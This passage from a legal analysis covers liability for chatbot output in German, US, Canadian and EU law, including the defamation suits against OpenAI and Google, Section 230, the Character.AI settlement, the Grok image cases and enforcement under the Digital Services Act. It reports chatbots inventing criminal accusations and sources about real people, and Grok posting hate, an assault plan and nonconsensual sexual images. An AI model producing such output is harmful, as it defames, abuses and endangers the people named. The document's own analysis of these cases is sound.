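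Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in the Hamm case. The judgment permits an appeal, but CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case in June only as not final, which does not show whether the clinic has filed one. German interim proceedings, such as the Munich case, end at the higher regional courts, so Google or the publishers would have to bring a full lawsuit before that dispute could reach the Federal Court of Justice.

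### Insults, hate speech and private chats

None of the five rulings dealt with hate speech, and most of the statements the courts banned were polite. The courts' reasoning would help some targets of offensive output more than others.

True but insulting text is the hardest to ban, since people must usually tolerate true statements about themselves. Germany also strongly protects insulting opinions, even harsh and exaggerated ones, unless they are nothing but abuse. But the Munich court gave a generated opinion less weight than a person's sincere view. If other courts agree, a politician whom Grok calls a traitor might win a ban against xAI more easily than against a voter who uses the same word. That would extend the Munich ruling, which relied mainly on the false facts behind the opinion.

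The two publishers could sue because the overview named them. It is doubtful that any individual could have sued to stop Google's advice about being alone with an African, which was hateful towards a whole group but named nobody. The finding that generated text is the company's own could still matter under other laws, because it removes the argument that the company only hosts what others say. The Munich court refused Google the protection that EU law gives to hosts because it considered the text Google's own.

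The Hamburg court's reasoning depends on the account being public, so it would not easily cover private chats. The Munich court's reasoning applies to them more easily, because an AI Overview also appears on one person's screen and the court did not require a larger audience. If a user asks a chatbot about a neighbour and it invents a conviction, the operator has likewise produced a new statement in its own system's words. An operator might reply that its chatbot displays a warning about mistakes, which the Munich overview did not. Under the Hamm judgment, a one-to-one chat can lead to liability, but only for commercial practices such as attracting patients.

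Operators have a better argument against liability when the user provoked the reply. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company must answer for false statements elicited by a leading question, because the questions to the clinic's chatbot were neutral. According to an editor's summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Munich court went further in a copyright case about a language model. It held that the operator generally controls the output and is liable for it, but that control can pass to a user who provokes the output, which simple prompts do not do.

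Many of Grok's worst posts were answers to leading questions, so xAI could try this defence. It would probably work better for a private chat than for a post on X, because the Hamburg court held xAI responsible for presenting the text on its own account, regardless of what the user had asked.

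## US and Canadian cases on liability for chatbot statements

In Germany, someone who wants a company to stop repeating a false statement does not have to prove fault. The American cases are mainly claims for money, and claimants must usually show that the company, or someone working for it, was at least careless. Constitutional protection for speech and a federal immunity for online services can also block these claims.

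### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation law varies by state, but the main requirements are similar. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion discussed below, lists five under that state's law: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the claimant, the third party's understanding that it is defamatory, and injury. One reader other than the claimant is enough for publication. The claimant must usually prove that the statement is false, and small errors don't make it false if the gist is true.

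The required degree of fault depends on who the claimant is. A private person must usually show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure, such as a politician or a well-known activist, must prove actual malice, a standard the US Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The claimant must prove it with clear and convincing evidence.

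When the defendant is an institution, the claimant must prove this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. A reporter and an editor read a newspaper article before it appears, but nobody at Google reads a chatbot's reply before the user does, so no employee can know then that it is false. Claimants therefore try to prove that employees already knew about the problem, usually from the claimants' own complaints.

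States differ more on whether a plaintiff must prove harm. Many presume that certain accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime, damage a person's reputation. Tennessee requires proof of some injury, though emotional distress can be enough.

### Why most insults are lawful

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, including court-awarded damages, with a few narrow exceptions that do not include hate speech. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a soldier's father could not recover damages from a church whose members had picketed near his son's funeral with signs attacking gay people and Catholics.

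An opinion cannot be defamatory unless it states or implies a provable fact. Grok called Donald Tusk a traitor, which an American court would very probably treat as political abuse rather than a factual claim. Defamation suits over hateful statements about large groups usually fail because the statements do not refer to a particular claimant. Grok's praise of Hitler and Google's advice about being alone with an African would give nobody a defamation claim.

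In the thread about the Texas flood, Grok misidentified a woman in a photo as the person who had mocked the dead children. Because this was a false statement of fact about an individual, she might have a claim if she could prove fault and harm, unlike the people insulted by the antisemitic remarks in the same thread.

Incitement and threats fall outside the First Amendment's protection, but both depend on the speaker's state of mind. Incitement requires intent to cause imminent lawless action. A threat loses protection only if the speaker at least disregarded a substantial risk that others would take it as one. Grok's plan for assaulting Will Stancil could frighten him as much as one written by a person, but it isn't clear whose state of mind a court would examine.

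### How far the cases have gone

A company that is sued can file a motion to dismiss, which argues that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. A ruling that denies the motion therefore doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. The case then moves to discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

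| Case | Main ruling | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, British Columbia | Damages for the customer, February 2024 | Final decision |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Final judgment in the trial court |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, Florida | Most claims allowed to proceed, May 2025 | Settlement, January 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Return to state court, January 2026 | No known ruling on defamation |
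| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Claim may proceed |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Part of the claim allowed to proceed, September 2026 | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

There are still few lawsuits over chatbot statements. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, published in Reason, the law professor Eugene Volokh counted two new cases as the eighth and ninth defamation claims of this kind in American courts.

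### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint filed by a gun rights group. The summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl found that the claim was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, any of which could have defeated the claim. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives two reasons: OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT sometimes produces inaccurate information, and Riehl admitted he had not believed the accusation.

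Walters also failed to prove fault. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that he was a public figure and could not show actual malice. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. But knowing that a model sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular answer is probably false, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the summary ChatGPT gave Riehl was probably false. The court found no negligence either.

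Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that the summary had caused him no actual loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can get punitive damages.

The ruling on fault would help developers in many cases involving a first-time error. The ruling on what a reader would believe is harder to apply elsewhere, because Riehl had access to the real complaint and knew the subject. Someone who looks up a builder or a new neighbour usually has nothing to compare the answer with. If a general warning were always enough, a company could escape liability for any accusation by adding a line of small print. DW reported that a Munich court rejected a similar argument by Google.

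### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google long before suing. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard with Gemini that month.

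Starbuck sent Google's legal department two further notices, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of sexual assault, claims that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and an invented conviction for assault. Starbuck alleges that the chatbot also made up sources to support these statements. Google did not argue that any of the 22 statements was true.

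All 22 statements at issue in Starbuck's defamation suit against Google are from 2025. He is not seeking damages for the Bard statements, but uses his complaints about them as evidence that Google knew of the problem. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) incorrectly described the lawsuit as one about Bard.

Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm. Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. Delaware's test for a motion to dismiss is unusually generous to claimants, who only have to describe a conceivable way to win. Google also accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

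To show publication, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not accuse the chatbot of constant falsehood and then rely on its output. Adams thought the chatbot might have tracked its users and reported the number correctly, and said she could not assume otherwise at that stage.

That number is very weak evidence, because a chatbot normally has no record of other people's conversations and language models readily invent precise figures. Discovery could produce better evidence, since Google may have logs of users' questions and the answers they received. Starbuck also said two people had asked him about accusations they had seen in Google's AI. He did not name them, and his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that they would probably have to testify.

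Google relied on *Walters* to argue that its warnings prevented readers from believing the statements. Adams distinguished the case because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, when it had evidence of the warnings OpenAI displayed. She did not know what Google's warnings looked like or who had seen them. Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the accusation, so one of OpenAI's arguments in Georgia may be less useful to Google.

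### The chatbot's supposed confession

To show actual malice, Starbuck argues in part that Google deliberately designed its AI to defame him. As evidence, he cites a chatbot reply that described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google said that manipulative prompts had probably produced the reply.

Adams called the theory "sensational" but did not reject it. She reasoned that the chatbot might be able to examine its own programming and might have accurately reported that Google had designed it to harm Starbuck. If so, Google would have acted deliberately, which is more than recklessness.

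Adams found only that she could not exclude, without evidence, the possibility that a chatbot's statements about its maker are reliable. A language model can usually describe its instructions if they are in the conversation, but it cannot inspect the decisions that shaped its training. Leading questions about political bias may well prompt a chatbot to say that it is biased. To prove this theory, Starbuck would need evidence from Google's records, such as instructions about him or training data chosen to make him look bad.

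His notices to the legal department are a more promising basis for proving actual malice. Neither side had supplied them, so Adams did not know what they contained. She thought it possible that they identified the 22 false statements, and that the employees responsible received them and could have acted but did nothing. Google objected that a notice to its lawyers was not a notice to its engineers. Adams replied that managing AI is a team effort, and that no established case law settled how the rule on an institution's state of mind applies to AI.

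At trial, Starbuck would have to prove each link in that chain. The hardest may be recklessness, because chatbots do not always repeat the same false claim. One later statement was that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. If his notices mentioned only sexual assault and the Capitol riot, a jury would have to decide whether they also made Google reckless about new accusations. A rule that covered only the reported claims would let a developer escape liability whenever its model invented a different one, while under a broad rule, one complaint about a serious error could expose the developer to liability for anything false its chatbot later said about the same person.

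Starbuck had described fear of attacks on himself and his family. Adams held that this was enough for a claim of emotional distress under either Delaware or Tennessee law, so she did not have to choose between the two states' laws on harm.

Robby Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a false claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. That case settled, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), so no court ruled on whether Meta was liable.

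### A false life sentence

James Keene's federal case raises the same problem of notice. Keene went to prison for a drug offence and later helped the FBI seek a confession from a suspected serial killer, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews told users that he was serving a life sentence, and later that he was serving it for murdering three women. The first answer cited Wikipedia, but according to his complaint, the article contained no such claim.

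Google argued in January 2026 that its warnings would keep ordinary users from treating the answers as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he found that the parties disputed whether a warning had appeared, and he treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice on subjects connected with his fame.

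Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which is a stricter test than the one Adams applied to Starbuck. Keene's partial success is therefore slightly stronger evidence that an ordinary defamation claim can get past the first stage, but it still does not establish that Google is liable.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that he complained to Google at least three times in 2025, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error. On 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an AI Overview allegedly repeated the claim about a life sentence. If he can prove this, Google will find it hard to argue that the answer was an unforeseeable accident, though he must still connect his complaints to Google with the people responsible for the product.

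Some of the newer statements in the lawsuit are weaker grounds for a claim. One described Keene as a former drug-dealing "kingpin", and another described his conviction as involving weapons as well as marijuana. Keene denies both details, but he did have a drug conviction, and Google could argue that the gist was true. Bot Mutiny also found inconsistent demands in the complaint, for at least $2.5 million on the first page and "$250.000.000" later.

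### Wolf River's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, may have the strongest claim of harm among the American cases. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024. Former customers said Google searches had led them to believe that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales, but no government had ever sued it.

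Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. The company also identifies in its complaint a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of Google's answer, even after the chief executive explained that it was false. This is evidence against the idea that people don't take AI Overviews as fact. One customer's belief does not prove that a reasonable reader would have believed the answer, but this customer had a financial reason to be careful.

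In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of financial loss. If it is a private figure, it may be able to win compensation by proving negligence. As evidence of negligence, it could point to any simple check of the answer against the cited pages that Google failed to make.

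The size of the loss is less certain. Wolf River claimed $24.7 million for 2024 and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. A jury would have to separate contracts lost because of Google from those lost for ordinary business reasons.

The only reported ruling so far concerned which court should hear the case. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court in Minnesota because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The 30 days began when Google received a letter with the $24.7 million figure. Neither court is known to have decided whether Google defamed Wolf River.

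### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

In the United States, intermediary immunity comes from Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act (1996), which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The immunity therefore covers only information from others. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps create a statement can lose immunity for it.

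As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text generated by a chatbot. Google's three arguments against Starbuck did not include Section 230, and OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters. The companies may have preferred defences with a clearer chance of success, or may have wanted to avoid a damaging precedent.

Most of the available opinion is against immunity, though the opinions cited here do not bind courts. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), recorded a few days after the Starbuck ruling, Volokh discusses why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have taken the same view. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that text that goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content would not be protected.

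A developer could reply that its model derives every answer from other people's text and a user's prompt. That argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats what others wrote. In August 2026, for example, Grok repeated an accusation that users had placed in their profiles. The argument is weak against Keene and Wolf River, who both allege that Google's answer contained claims missing from its sources. A false summary of a real page falls in between, because the model introduces the error while describing a subject taken from the page.

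Courts could use the test from a housing case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), to decide whether a chatbot's maker is immune from liability for its statements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether the website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. It denied immunity for questions that the website required users to answer about their sex and sexual orientation, but allowed it for an open box in which users could write whatever they liked. A model that falsely adds a murder to someone's biography seems to meet the test for material contribution.

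Even if a court extended Section 230 to chatbots, the law might now protect companies less. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, say this removes the law's main benefit, which was ending bad cases early and cheaply. A company that loses an early argument about Section 230 would probably have to continue with the case before it could appeal. The ruling concerned social media companies, but the court covers California, where Google and OpenAI are based.

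### Chatbot output as speech and as a product

Claimants can avoid some difficulties of defamation law by arguing that the chatbot is a defective product. Megan Garcia took this approach in much of her lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations on the app.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and that its users had a right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because in her view the company had not explained why words put together by a language model should count as speech.

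Conway also allowed product liability claims based on defects in the app's design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not claims based on the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply. Garcia could describe a missing filter as a design defect, but its absence would matter only because of the words it would have blocked.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case. They had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits. No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed what Conway had said about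 speech.

Her hesitation may not help people whom a chatbot defames. A rule that output is not speech would make it easier for governments to regulate chatbots, but a company could then argue that it had made no statement. Courts can avoid this problem by treating the output as something the company communicates, without deciding how far the Constitution protects it.

### Rival claims about Grok's images

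The lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images often depend on who made the content. Defamation is a poor fit for these cases because viewers may know that an image is fake, and claimants have looked for other legal grounds.

In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. Her complaint described Grok as an unreasonably dangerous product. xAI countersued in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere, a claim that did not depend on who had made the images.

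Terms of service can keep a dispute over a chatbot's statements out of court. Jeffery Battle, an American businessman, sued Microsoft after Bing's chatbot confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. In 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms, so there was no public ruling on whether the answer was defamatory. Someone who has never used the chatbot, such as a stranger in a photo that a user uploads, would be harder to force into arbitration because they have usually not agreed to any terms.

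The states that sued at the end of 2026 attribute the images mainly to xAI's choices. Their allegations about Grok's "spicy mode" and ignored staff warnings concern how the product was designed and what xAI knew, much like the claims that Conway allowed against Character Technologies. To prove these allegations, the states would not have to show that anyone at xAI saw or approved a particular image.

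xAI's own lawsuit against a user in July 2026 puts the emphasis on the person who typed the request. This has some force, because Grok did not choose the victims, and the user decided to turn an ordinary photo into a sexual one. But the model created the altered body, and xAI's account on X published many of the results. Software for editing photos by hand leaves far more of that work to the user.

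xAI might win damages from a user for breaking its rules and still have to pay the person in the image. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating information, so both the user and xAI could qualify. Under the reasoning in *Roommates.com*, the user's request would protect xAI only if the company had not materially contributed to the unlawful part of the image.

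Later in July, xAI also sued Minnesota over a law that bans technology for making fake nude images (Levy and Ortutay, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota*, 2026). The company claims that the law violates the First Amendment (KFGO, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues to stop Minnesota law banning nudification technology*, 2026).

That defence could conflict with a claim that users alone made the images. If xAI argues that Grok's output is its own expression, opponents can reply that the output did not come from "another" content provider, so Section 230 does not apply. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), when it treated TikTok's video recommendations as the company's own speech and denied it immunity for them. xAI could avoid the problem by relying on its users' right to create images, as Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive words.

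### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known Canadian decision involved Air Canada. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow refunds after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

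Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

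To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was wrong because the airline had not taken reasonable care, and that relying on the answer had caused a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

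The decision is final but does not bind other courts or tribunals. It is also a poor fit for offensive replies, because a person insulted by a chatbot has not relied on the insult to buy anything. Its answer to the argument about separate responsibility is more widely useful, because that argument does not depend on whether the reply concerned a fare or a crime.

A Canadian whom a chatbot falsely accuses would normally sue for defamation, and Canadian defamation law favours claimants more than American law does. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to adopt the actual malice standard in 1995. A claimant generally need not prove fault or falsity, and the defendant must prove that the accusation was true or establish another defence. Canada also has no general statute equivalent to Section 230. The Canadian whom Grok falsely named as Charlie Kirk's killer could therefore have a better chance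 against xAI in a Canadian court than in an American one, although collecting damages from a foreign company might require a second proceeding.

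## Regulators, prosecutors and new laws

Grok's praise of Hitler gave nobody a defamation claim, but a regulator can open a case on its own initiative, without an injured claimant. It can also demand internal documents and, under some laws, make a company change how its product works. A private claimant usually gets money or a ban on particular statements. But a regulator's fine goes to the state, so the people a chatbot insulted may receive nothing.

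Prosecutors can also act without a claimant, but they do so to punish a crime. Most serious crimes require intent, which is hard to prove when a chatbot generated the text.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, sets basic duties for most online services and stricter ones for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these larger services, which include X and Google Search, and is their main supervisor.

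Each year, a designated service has to do three things:

1. It must assess the systemic risks that come from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it. These include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, gender-based violence, and harm to children or to anyone's physical or mental health.
2. It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.
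3. It must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance.

A company must also assess a new feature before release if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

The act does not define hate speech. Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member country, so Holocaust denial is illegal content wherever a country bans it. Lawful text can still matter to the risk assessment. The act would probably not require Google to delete its advice about being alone with an African, but if AI Overviews often gave such advice, Google might have to treat that as a risk to the right to non-discrimination.

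When the European Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and later publish preliminary findings. The company can then inspect the file and reply before any final decision. For example, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission wants Meta to consider verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report and training its reviewers better. A person who lost money to one scam would probably not be able to get a court to order all these changes. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

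The procedure is slow. The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings.

### Poland's complaint and the Grok investigation

After Grok produced abusive remarks about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other Polish politicians in July 2025, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would ask the European Commission to investigate X. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he said. This statement does not cover the rights of people who use chatbots.

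Poland's government was complaining about insults to its own leader, so it helped that the Commission would make the decision. In January 2026 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill to put the act into effect in Poland, arguing that it would let officials censor the internet.

The European Commission sent X questions in September 2025 that covered Grok's antisemitic posts, but it opened a formal case only after the flood of sexualised images. It does not appear to have opened a separate case about the Polish insults. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the formal case began on 26 January and concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. The Commission also extended an investigation, opened in December 2023, into X's system for choosing which posts people see.

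Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that the legal basis for the case is the duties to assess and reduce risks. Those duties cover text as well as images. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts. The Commission could therefore examine Grok's hateful replies in the same case, though it might decide the case on the images alone.

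X's own reports may be the strongest evidence against it. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, which the act also covers, though X could argue that it is a separate product. Vergnolle's argument is convincing for the account that posts replies on X, because users request those replies on X and they appear in its threads, but it is less convincing for the standalone app. Timing may excuse the omission from X's earliest report, since X's duties began in August 2023 and xAI did not release Grok until that November, but it does not excuse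 the omission by 2025.

The Commission has already fined the online shop Temu €200 million for a poor assessment, which relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining Temu's own service (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate). An assessment that leaves out a chatbot altogether seems at least as deficient.

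However, Vergnolle overstates one piece of evidence by treating the campaign group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images.

The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Its first case against X took two years to produce a fine, and at a similar pace it would decide on Grok in early 2028. By then, the version of Grok that prompted the case may be several versions out of date.

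### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to the act's strictest rules, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

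OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks listed above, undergo yearly audits, set up a compliance team and give regulators data. The Commission will supervise the company together with Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base.

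These duties could help ordinary users more than the Grok case, because most people talk to ChatGPT in private. A serious assessment would have to estimate how often ChatGPT produces illegal hate speech or abuses its users, and whether its safeguards work as well in Polish or Greek as in English. Outside auditors have struggled to find that out.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI might argue that a reply written without a search falls outside the rules. It might also claim the leniency that German courts show to search engines in defamation cases. The Munich ruling on AI Overviews would be an obstacle, because the court treated the overview as Google's own statement even though Google Search is also a designated search engine.

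Broad duties like these may also encourage over-blocking, because a company risks a large fine if it blocks too little but loses almost nothing when it suppresses a harmless reply. The Commission usually answers that the act does not require companies to remove lawful content, and that they must consider freedom of expression when they reduce risks. Users can also challenge a platform's decision to delete their posts, but that right was designed for published content and probably doesn't help someone whose chatbot refuses a harmless question.

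### A separate fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the act. The Commission considered X's blue checkmark deceptive, since anyone could buy one. The other breaches concerned X's archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. The fine did not concern Grok or hate speech.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X proposed to correct the breaches, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

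In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge, Cook and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, said the Commission was trying to regulate American companies that were "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". US officials have also criticised the act as censorship.

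Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that it enforced them objectively and with plenty of evidence. The Commission has the better argument on jurisdiction, since X offers its network to people in the EU and runs it there through an Irish company. The charge of censorship is weak against this fine, because none of the three breaches was a failure to delete posts. It would be stronger against a future decision that faulted X for Grok's lawful but hateful replies.

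American pressure could still affect the Grok case. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot act firmly over sexual images of children, which are the most clearly illegal, it is unlikely to do so over more disputed content.

### Blocking orders in Turkey and Asia

Governments can act much faster by blocking a chatbot or its posts. On 9 July 2025, within a day or so of Grok's insults to President Erdoğan, a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's content to protect public order. Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation, which the lawyer Yaman Akdeniz said concerned about 50 posts.

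Such an order hides posts from people in one country but does not improve the chatbot's later replies. The Turkish order also helped enforce a law that makes insulting the president a crime punishable by up to four years in prison. Prosecutors have used this law against many ordinary critics. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a conviction under the law had violated freedom of expression, and that a head of state should not have special protection from criticism.

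Some of Grok's Turkish posts were crude abuse that few people would defend, but a law that covers those posts also covers a chatbot's accurate summary of harsh criticism. To keep its chatbot available in Turkey, an operator might make it avoid the subject of Erdoğan altogether.

Even democracies with strong protection for speech can be tempted to police chatbots' opinions. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from four American companies because their chatbots had supposedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested this might be a deceptive business practice, although such a ranking is plainly an opinion.

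In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok over its sexualised images. All three restored access by 1 February. Malaysia did so after X announced further safeguards, and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. A block can therefore give a government bargaining power over a product, but it is hard to say how much these blocks achieved because many other countries were also pressing X in the same weeks.

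### The French criminal investigation

Prosecutors in Paris began investigating X in July 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. In November they expanded the investigation to include Grok's denial of the Holocaust, and later its sexual deepfakes. Denying the Nazi crimes against humanity is an offence in France, punishable by up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The law therefore covers a false and hateful statement even if it names no living person.

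On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors' office said the absence of those it had summoned would not stop the investigation. French authorities have also reported Musk to their American counterparts, according to Lecourrier.vn. X denies wrongdoing and considers the investigation political. No trial over Grok's output is known to have started.

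Holocaust denial would be harder to prove against an individual than the charge over the images. Prosecutors would have to link a particular person to a reply that Grok generated automatically and show that this person had the necessary intent. The post stayed online for two days, which might help them if they could prove that someone at X knew about it and chose to leave it up. For the images, they could point to decisions that people at the companies made over several weeks, while the problem was in the news.

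### The EU ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* sets out penalties of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them or go to court.

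The ban also covers apps that don't advertise themselves as undressing tools. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers need adequate safeguards against such images, such as safe prompt design or systems that detect abuse. A general chatbot that edits photos could break the rule if it complied with plain requests for them, as Grok did. The ban applies to the tool itself, however few people use it, whereas the Digital Services Act mostly deals with how large services manage their risks.

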